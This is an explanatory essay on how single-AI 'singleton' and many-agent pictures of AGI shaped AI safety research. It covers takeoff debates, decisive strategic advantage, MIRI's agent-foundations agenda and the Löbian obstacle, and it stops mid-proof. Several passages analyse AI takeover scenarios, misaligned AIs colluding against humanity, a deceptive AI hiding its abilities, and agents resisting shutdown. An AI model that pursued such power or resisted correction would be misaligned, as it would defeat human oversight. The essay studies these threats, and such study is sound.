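# How singleton and society-of-agents pictures of AGI shaped AI safety research

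## What do "singleton" and "society of agents" mean?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of its work concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers have had to imagine them, and since about 2000 they have mostly used one of two pictures. In the first, a single AI pulls ahead of everything else, pursues one goal with great skill, and ends up in control of the future. The usual shorthand for this is "singleton", a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for something much broader. In the second, called a "society of agents", many AI systems trade, compete and combine. No single system matters that much, and both the impressive abilities and the dangers come from their interaction.

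Someone who expects a single AI will worry about its goal and whether anyone can switch it off, while someone who expects many AIs will worry about collusion, or about a market of individually well-behaved programs producing a result nobody wanted. It is harder to settle whether these pictures changed what researchers worked on or only framed work they would have done anyway, and doing so requires defining some terms first.

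### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Whether it has to be a single AI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares competing definitions and describes an economic family of them, in which AGI is "a system, or collection of systems" that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people and more cheaply. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) rejects the economic test because the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. It recommends reporting an AI system's cognitive profile instead, which presumes a particular system to test.

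An agent, loosely, is a system that pursues goals with some independence. No stricter definition is generally accepted. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) split the idea into five properties: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. They also note that AI companies emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on completing tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's focuses on a language model directing its own process and tool use.

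An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Alignment is the work of making the system pursue what its principal wants or what people generally want, which can differ. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which can be a person, an institution or all of humanity. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), alignment covers behaviour, goals and values, but current work tends to emphasise behaviour.

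A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. To find the expected number for an action *a*, take each possible outcome *o*, multiply its number by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A unified optimiser is one AI system that acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single function that assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the function assigns 0 to getting nothing, 4 to a small prize and 10 to a large one. The system will turn down the small prize for a fair coin toss between the large prize and nothing, since the toss is worth 5 on average. Its behaviour has to fit such a function, but the numbers need not be stored anywhere inside it. Burden and colleagues point out that people do not obviously behave this way, so human-level intelligence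 cannot require it, but they leave the matter open for AI.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as any way of organising the world that puts "a single decision-making agency" at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether it qualifies depends on which other agencies are close enough to interfere. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, while two agencies too far apart to affect each other could both be singletons.

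Under this definition, a singleton need not be an AI. A superintelligent machine (one far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) would be a singleton if nothing could thwart its plans, but Bostrom also lists a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic. In another of his examples, all advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them. A moral code could also be a singleton if it spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and could check who was complying.

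A singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide how it acts.

The examples share an ability to solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race or preventing a scramble for space that wastes resources everyone would rather have kept. Bostrom also saw a danger: if a singleton went bad, there would be no other states to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as might happen when a single state goes bad. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. That forecast is weaker than it sounds, since it would come true if the United Nations slowly grew into a real world government over several centuries.

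### Four questions and four cases

So a singleton can be a society of agents. The two pictures look like opposites because each bundles together answers to four questions that can come apart:

- Is the AI one system or many parts?
- Does it act as if maximising one utility function?
- Does one actor hold decisive power (a unipolar world), or do several (a multipolar one)?
- Does it serve one principal or many?

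In Burden and colleagues' summary of the older argument for extinction risk, a jump in progress produces a goal-directed superintelligent AI able to dominate the rest of the world. This bundles together one system, one goal and one holder of power. The society picture also bundles separate ideas. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes AGI as possibly a "state of affairs", a mature and decentralised economy of agents, which combines many parts with many purposes and dispersed control.

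Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguished two of the questions by counting human stakeholders and AI systems separately. In their notation, "single/multi" means one human stakeholder and several AI systems, and "multi/single" means several stakeholders and one AI system. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. To decide what counts as several systems, they use an admittedly rough rule, "operational separation": the units run on physically or virtually separate hardware, with high bandwidth inside each unit and relatively low bandwidth between units.

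Here is how four cases come out.

| Case | One system or many parts? | One utility function? | Who holds decisive power? | One principal or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of copies of one model, run by one company | One model, thousands of running copies | Possibly, if the copies share an aim | Depends on the company's rivals | One, or as many as the company has customers |
| A market of narrow services | Many parts | No | Usually several actors | Many |
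| Two rival superintelligences | Two systems | Perhaps one each, none for the pair | Two actors | One each, or none |
| A democratic world state | Many parts | Not in general | One actor | Many |

It is hard to say whether copies of the same model are one agent or many. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether a swarm of seventeen instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but this raises the question of whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goal, and the paper says general principles are hard to find. Under Critch and Krueger's rule, the copies are many systems as long as they exchange relatively little information.

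Identical copies can have shared or conflicting goals. They share a goal if every copy is meant to help finish the company's new chip. But if each copy's goal is to finish its own task, they may fight over the same computer time because they are identical. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that building a group from copies of one base model reduces misalignment within it. That seems right when the copies share a goal, but is much less clear when each has its own task to finish. Using identical copies also doesn't determine how powerful the company is, since it could rank first or fifth in the world.

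A market of narrow services is closest to the pure society picture. But it could still exist within a singleton if the authority enforcing its contracts were strong enough to resist every challenge.

Conversely, a unified optimiser need not be a singleton. Two rival superintelligences could each be completely single-minded, but there is no singleton as long as each can threaten the other. Each might serve the government that built it or, if alignment failed, nobody. Whether they would strike a bargain that made them act as one agent is a separate dispute.

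The democratic world state is a singleton that needs neither a utility function nor AI. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three equally large blocs of voters rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. An AI system that served such a state would also have to serve people who disagree. This problem is called pluralistic alignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing and balancing the sometimes conflicting preferences of different groups.

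### Older roots

Both pictures are older than AI safety research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the passage, which Burden and colleagues quote, Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

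The lone-AI picture owes a lot to this argument. The argument implies a series of better and better machines, but it does not establish that they share a goal or that only one laboratory has them. The conclusion that one AI would be in charge needs further premises, mainly about how fast and how locally AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it, the period that researchers call takeoff.

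The word "society" came from a different source, *The Society of Mind*, in which Minsky (1986) tried to explain how a mind could be made of parts that have no minds. Minsky called these parts agents, which is nearly the reverse of the modern usage, since each one does something too simple to need any thought. In the main example, a child stacks blocks. An agent named Builder makes towers by calling on other agents to find a block, get it and put it on top. Inside, Builder is a few switches that turn one another on and off, but from outside it appears to know how to build towers. Minsky used the word "agency" for this outside view. All of these agents are parts of one child, so a society of mind is still a single actor and is no precedent for a world in which power is spread out.

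The market version is a better precedent. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. In one possible design, the owners of storage and processor time charge the programs that use them. Each program passes the cost on to whatever it serves, perhaps with a royalty added, and the end user pays for everything. A program that sells its output for more than its inputs cost is adding value, as measured by what the rest of the system pays, so prices can guide thousands of programs without a planner who understands the whole system. Because negotiating small transactions costs too much, Miller and Drexler expected small programs to be grouped into something like firms, leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

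Miller and Drexler cite Minsky but make a bolder claim: human society may be the most intelligent system now known, even though its members have diverse goals and society as a whole typically has none. They measure a system's intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve when other people set them, and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. If that measure is sound, as it seems to be, then very general ability does not require a unified optimiser. Drexler returned to this point about thirty years later.

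### How to tell whether a picture shaped an agenda

The most direct evidence that a picture of AGI shaped people's research is that they give it as their reason for doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues do this. They write that safety research has rested on the assumption of a monolithic AGI, that general ability may first appear in a network of systems none of which is general alone, and that safeguards should be designed with this possibility in mind. Such statements are some evidence of influence, but people often write their introductions after choosing their topic, and a large claim about the future makes a good opening paragraph.

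The evidence that a picture shaped research is better when the list of problems changes along with the picture. *Institutional AI* (2026) adopts the network picture from Tomašev and colleagues, and its main research question shifts from which prompts or training techniques get compliant outputs from a model to which environments make compliance an agent's best response over repeated dealings with others. Answering the new question requires work on rules and incentives, which more training on a single model would not supply.

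The hardest condition to meet is that rival explanations should fit less well, and many claims of influence look shaky here. Tomašev and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its outputs, among the methods developed with a single powerful AI in mind. That may be right, but a company that sells access to one model needs that model to behave well, whatever its staff believe about the long-run future. Critch and Krueger also suggest that the field focuses on one human and one AI because that case is conceptually simpler and still difficult.

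Funding and technology also shaped the research. According to Burden and colleagues, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, drew talent and money into the field, and the boom encouraged experiments where there had been mostly theory. The clearest evidence that a picture of AGI influenced research would therefore be an agenda that had no product behind it, had no existing system to test it on, and made sense chiefly to people who expected a unified optimiser. The early mathematical research on ideal reasoning agents is the obvious candidate.

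## Why did early researchers expect one system to come out on top?

The researchers who did that mathematical work tended to expect a unified optimiser to end up in charge, and what persuaded them was an argument about takeoff. It begins with Good's intelligence explosion and adds some claims about who would benefit from one. In full, it has five premises:

1. AI can do the work of improving AI, so progress speeds itself up.
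2. The gains stay mostly inside the project that made them.
3. A small lead therefore grows into a large one.
4. A large enough lead is a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an edge big enough to let one actor dominate the whole world.
5. The leader uses the advantage to form a singleton.

### The case for an explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), developed the argument while hoping to build the winning system. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of old forecasts, the institute was asking for money on its website in 2006 to create a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was about giving such a system goals that would persist as it rewrote itself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the system should do roughly what humanity would want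 if people knew more and had thought about it for longer. That goal makes sense for a system that will settle matters for everyone, but would be odd for one product among thousands.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later gave the fullest statement of the argument, comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. With the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not arrived late. For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky offered the comparison as an illustration, not as evidence, but it shows why people who agree that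 AI will improve AI can expect such different futures.

The evidence came mainly from evolution. Natural selection did not need exponentially more time to get from early hominids to modern humans, which suggests that intelligence doesn't become drastically harder to improve as it rises. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own code or move to more hardware. These points are decent support for the first premise, but they don't establish a value for *k*. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard a general AI would be to improve.

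Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the idea as a rough equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance then stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially.

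Bostrom thought recalcitrance might even drop around human level. One reason was the text an AI had yet to read. With a ten-year-old's understanding and a computer's reading speed, it might get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks and know more than anyone alive. This scenario has held up poorly, because language models read much of the internet long before they could do most human jobs. His other reason was that the owner of working software could use spare hardware to run many copies of it. This has held up better, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

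### Hanson's objections

These arguments do not settle whether the growth stays within one project or spreads across many. Yudkowsky gave an example of each. Human ancestors pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees. China was growing at about 8% a year when Australia was growing at about 3%, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge from other countries. The second premise requires AI projects to be more like species than countries, with improvements staying mostly within the project that made them.

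The economist Robin Hanson thought AI systems would be more like countries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two had argued about this since 2008. ("Foom" is a fast, local jump in capability that takes weeks or hours.) Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

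The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that worked on this for years. But the team didn't take over anything, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

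This example counts strongly against a small team with clever tools, but less against a company that can run a hundred thousand copies of a capable AI researcher, since that company would have the large community in-house.

Hanson also listed the conditions under which the best competitor beats the others by a lot. Leads widen when past wins help with future ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and suggested others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. In his view, Engelbart's tools had too little recursivity, while human brains had enough. The two had much the same model but disagreed about which factor mattered most.

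Yudkowsky and Hanson made predictions about whether improvements would spread between AI systems, which people can now check. Yudkowsky looked at the incompatible systems presented at AGI conferences and expected improvements to stay where they were made. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs did after an early period that included steam, and improvements to spread after that. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson was right on this point, which seems clearly correct. Almost every leading system is now a neural network, usually of a type called a transformer, and an improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text.

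Hanson's claim that accumulated content matters more than architecture has a mixed record. Yudkowsky was right to expect little from Hanson's favoured example, Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand. But language models owe much of their ability to an immense quantity of text, which supports Hanson's general claim. Computing power also mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. If content and hardware matter this much, a person or an AI working in isolation would find it hard to pull ahead with a single discovery.

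All this weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. A company can refuse to share a technique that is easy to copy, and it has more reason for secrecy if its rivals could adopt the technique in a week. Yudkowsky made a similar argument that an AI that can exploit a discovery very quickly does better by keeping it than by selling it to a rival with different goals.

Hanson's remaining objection was that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would all improve together, with no single member doing more than a small part of the work. The economy could still grow fast enough to double in somewhere between a month and a year. By 2013, Yudkowsky took this possibility somewhat more seriously because open-source chess programs, which share their improvements, had progressed quickly. People could still miss out on the growth, much as a country with closed borders does, because new algorithms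 don't transfer to human brains.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve. Capability doubles every *d* weeks and one project is *L* weeks ahead. At any time *t*, the leader's advantage is

2^(*t*/*d*) / 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*) = 2^(*L*/*d*)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a one-month lead | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Week | About 20 times | About 8,000 times |
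| Month | 2 times | 8 times |
| Six months | 1.12 times | 1.41 times |
| Year | 1.06 times | 1.19 times |

The *t* cancels out, so on a shared exponential curve the leader stays ahead by the same factor forever, and the third premise is false as stated. But that factor can be huge from the start if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead. In Yudkowsky's most extreme case, a lead of seven days is enough to produce a singleton. For a seven-day lead to give a factor of 8,000 on a plain exponential curve, capability would have to double every thirteen hours.

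The ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's grows only if capability grows faster than exponentially for at least part of the time. If capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to *C*^*p*, where *p* is unknown, the ratio grows when *p* is above 1, stays constant when *p* equals 1, and shrinks towards 1 when *p* is below 1.

In Bostrom's own example, progress accelerates in this way. A project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and only three more to reach strong superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined. A rival six months behind is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes in month twelve. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first reaches the top and starts down the other side.

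Six months is a realistic lead by historical standards. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War and found that the leader was ahead of the nearest follower by anywhere from one month (human spaceflight) to sixty months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). Two projects would therefore be very unlikely to go through takeoff at the same time if it lasted minutes to days. If it lasted months or years, they might or might not overlap, and if it lasted decades, several projects would almost certainly go through it together.

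All these sums are hard to interpret because capability has no natural unit. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A factor of 1.4 could therefore mean very little, or it could be the difference between failing and succeeding at something extremely important.

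### Slow against fast takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took over as the main defender of gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would transform the world before the leader emerged, and the leader would have rivals with systems almost as good.

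Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be fast compared with current growth. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom kept "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could easily be moderate in Bostrom's. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

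Yudkowsky replied by again comparing chimpanzees with humans. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for skill at technology, so a large improvement was still easy to make. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would make such improvements early. This seems to make the analogy much weaker.

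Yudkowsky had a better reply about the economic test. Output figures might look ordinary until very late, because regulators can keep AI out of much of the economy and a deceptive AI can hide its abilities.

A slow takeoff also doesn't rule out a single winner. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, and the table above shows one way it could happen. If every project speeds up together, the same three-month lead means a larger gap in capability each year.

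### From a lead to a singleton

Participants in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, considered the suggestion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant objected that an AI would not need to outproduce everyone if it could steal, or take control of a small but crucial part of the economy, such as the armies. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to get away with seizing theirs.

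Bostrom also expected governments to intervene. A state that thought a project was close to takeoff would probably nationalise it, and a state that couldn't acquire a foreign project might destroy it. A decisive advantage would still be possible, but a government would be more likely than a small group of programmers to hold it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set economics aside and treat the problem as one of timing. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second survives only if it has a defence ready. There is one winner whenever

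attack time < lag + defence time

If the lag between the two projects averages 60 days, an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes 30, with the defence still taking three, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The length of takeoff doesn't affect these results, because the model assumes that takeoff lasts equally long for both AIs. This weakens Yudkowsky and Bostrom's case less than it seems to, because a faster takeoff would probably produce an AI that also plans attacks faster. The lag would still depend on when people had started the two projects, so faster attacks would make a single winner more likely.

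The fifth premise concerns motive. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its position to rule the world, although Bertrand Russell and some other prominent intellectuals advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom thought an AI could have an advantage over any government because its parts need not have preferences of their own, so none of them would leak its plans or defect to a rival. A participant in KatjaGrace's discussion added that an AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules might accept a gamble that the United States would have refused, such as a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction.

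The argument needs a unified optimiser mostly at this last step, where the winner is expected to take complete control. The first four premises could all be true of a company or a country. But companies and countries are full of people who disagree, get frightened and have scruples, and the last step depends on the winner having no such internal restraints.

In Chapter 11 of the book, Bostrom considers multipolar outcomes, in which nobody wins, though *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, remarks on how little space they get. With cheap machine substitutes and little regulation, wages fall to about the price of the machine, possibly below what a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income. If new digital minds can draw on a common pool of resources, they multiply until the resources run short. The second half of the chapter, as *Superintelligence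 18* summarises it, adds that the AI minds might live much like slaves. Readers of *Superintelligence* could therefore conclude that a world of many AIs was less likely than a singleton and not much more reassuring.

### The premises in 2026

The first premise has held up best. Leading laboratories now rely on AI for most of their programming and for some of the research itself. The time each round of improvement takes has weakened the argument. Today's systems store most of their ability in billions of learned numbers, and a much better system usually needs a new training run. If a run takes four months, a three-month lead is less than one generation of models, and the lower rows of the table apply. Extra researchers, human or artificial, also have to wait for chips and electricity.

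This could change, because the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, can improve without retraining, and somebody may find a way for models to keep learning after they are built. But for a singleton to emerge by the classic route now, the leader's capability has to double in much less time than its lead lasts, and keep doubling that fast for many rounds without running into diminishing returns. The leader then has to turn that capability into control before its rivals catch up or join forces against it.

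*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known recent story in which much of this happens. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and each model speeds it up more than the last. Chinese spies steal one of the models, but the Chinese company DeepCent stays somewhat behind. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain's misaligned AI makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone. Even in this story, the singleton comes from a bargain between two systems, neither of which has defeated the other.

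The real race is also close. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best openly downloadable models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Public releases are an imperfect guide to the gap because the companies hold stronger models back. Still, a lead of months is decisive only if capability doubles in weeks or if the next few months contain a very important threshold. Yudkowsky and Bostrom always allowed that projects might be close before takeoff, so the close race doesn't refute them, but their argument now depends entirely on how fast capability ends up growing.

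### No second try

Anyone who accepts all five premises should want to align the first system and have the method ready before that system exists. A mistake would be permanent, because the misaligned AI could prevent anyone from correcting it. Yudkowsky wrote that "we probably only get one chance", and thought that being nearly right would not help much, just as dialling 90% of a phone number correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you meant to call. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online companion to a recent book, still says there is no room for error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues for much broader preparation, describes the all-or-nothing view as common among people who expect superintelligence.

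With many AIs, less depends on each attempt to build an aligned one. Yudkowsky thought that one friendly AI among a million cooperating ones might still secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar case for multipolar outcomes. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner will probably be misaligned, whereas a large population will contain many aligned systems that can side with humanity. This argument holds only if the chances are independent. If every laboratory uses the same flawed training method, the whole population could be misaligned.

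The same premises can also support racing. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage" and argues that democracies need to get there first, partly because every month of lead is a month for safety work. Yudkowsky had seen that a careful project that made its AI prove each change to itself was safe would move more slowly than less careful rivals. That made it urgent to work out the mathematics of such proofs early.

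Bostrom gave another reason to concentrate on the lone project, which is that private individuals can do the most good in scenarios where governments haven't noticed what is coming. He suggested that activists might focus their planning on those scenarios even if they thought governments would probably end up in control. Some of the attention that went to a small team and its single AI may therefore have come from people who didn't expect that future.

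## Which research problems came from picturing one unified optimiser?

Most of the early mathematical work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its staff had no advanced AI to test, but they expected that somebody would eventually build an agent much smarter than people, and that the agent would resist correction if it had the wrong goal.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out what MIRI thought people should study before superintelligence was built. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers fix their mistakes. The paper's original title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which appears in MIRI's *Our new technical research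 agenda overview*, better describes the kind of system they had in mind.

Soares and Fallenstein explained their method with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves don't follow from one another by necessity. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too big to search, but anyone who knows about it can understand what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar idealised description of general intelligence, and thought testing alone could never justify enough confidence in a superintelligent system.

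### The six problems

The agenda's first topic was realistic world-models. The standard ideal of learning is Solomonoff induction, which covers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of about 2^(−*n*), so simpler explanations count for more. This assumes the learner sits outside the environment and receives data through a channel, but a real agent is a physical part of the world it learns about. The problem of naturalised induction is to say which possible worlds contain the agent, how much weight each should get, and how to score the agent's performance.

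A related problem, ontology identification, is how an agent can apply its goal after its model of the world changes. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model of physics that has no simple atoms, it needs some way to identify diamond in the new model.

Neither problem matters much for a program that translates contracts, since its designers can draw the boundary between the program and the world. Both problems matter more for an agent that acts freely in the world over a long time, whether or not it is the only such agent.

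The second topic is decision theory. The formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome given each action, including actions the agent won't take. But if the agent is a deterministic program, it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had produced a different output.

Soares and Fallenstein's example is an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent treats its copy's move as fixed, defecting always scores higher, so both defect and get 1. But the copies can't make different moves, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each. The right choice is less clear if the other program makes the same move only 98% of the time. If the agent may take this correlation into account, cooperating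 yields 2.94 on average and defecting yields 1.08, and cooperating is better whenever the programs match more than about 71% of the time. A theory of "logical counterfactuals" would have to settle whether the agent may do so. This problem seems more important in a world of many AIs, where companies run thousands of copies of the same model.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that pure reasoning could settle. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The research problem is to assign mathematical statements sensible probabilities, which a reasoner with limited time can approximate and then improve. Every real reasoner faces this problem, so it has little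 to do with whether there is one AI or a million. Logicians had also been assigning probabilities to sentences since at least the 1950s.

The fourth topic, Vingean reflection, is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. An agent that builds a smarter successor can't check everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor. Of the six topics, this one depends most on the expectation that AI systems will improve themselves.

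Soares and Fallenstein included corrigibility under error tolerance. A corrigible agent reasons as though it might be flawed in dangerous ways, and so accepts correction. The shutdown problem is a small version of this, in which the task is to write a utility function for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from carrying on and 0 from being shut down, it will try to prevent the press. If shutting down is worth 20, it will press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" adds a correction term that makes carrying on and being shut down equally good in expectation. This removes the incentive to interfere, but an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to put one in the next agent it builds.

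Another idea was to give the agent an incentive to have a low impact on the world, which is difficult because even its memory chips are physical objects. Soares and Fallenstein mention an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator but instead turned the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Telling the algorithm to use only its own hardware would not have ruled this out.

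Corrigibility would still matter with many AIs, because any agent that plans well enough can work out that it won't finish its task if someone switches it off. But a failure of corrigibility in one AI would be less disastrous if people and other systems could contain it. The demand that a corrigibility method work on the first try comes from the takeoff argument.

The last problem is value specification. A superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because "without doing anything bad" is extremely hard to write down. An alternative is to have the system learn values from examples. But if the training data labels happy people as good and suffering people as bad, a system that learns the simplest rule fitting the data might build a lot of animatronic dolls with happy faces. Soares and Fallenstein wanted systems that notice when the data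 doesn't settle a question and ask their operators. The full problem of giving a machine an acceptable view of everything people care about arises mainly if the machine will have power over everything. A system that only reads tumour scans still has to do what its users want, but it needs to know much less about human values.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned Vingean reflection into a precise problem by studying "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so the pattern repeats like floor tiles. They refined the work with other mathematicians at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft.

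Imagine a parent agent that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal theory T, which contains the usual axioms of arithmetic and a description of the world. The parent wants to build a faster child that follows the same rule and also uses T. By reading the child's code, the parent can prove:

*If the child takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.*

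But what the parent needs to know is:

*If the child takes an action, then the action is safe.*

To get from the first statement to the second, the parent has to prove in T that whatever T proves to be safe is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible, even though the parent already relies on T for everything. T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P.

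Here is the proof. Write □P for "T proves P". Three facts hold for any theory of this kind:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- T proves that □(P → Q) implies □P → □Q.
- T proves that □P implies □□P.

Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then P". Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

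1. L → (□L → P), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
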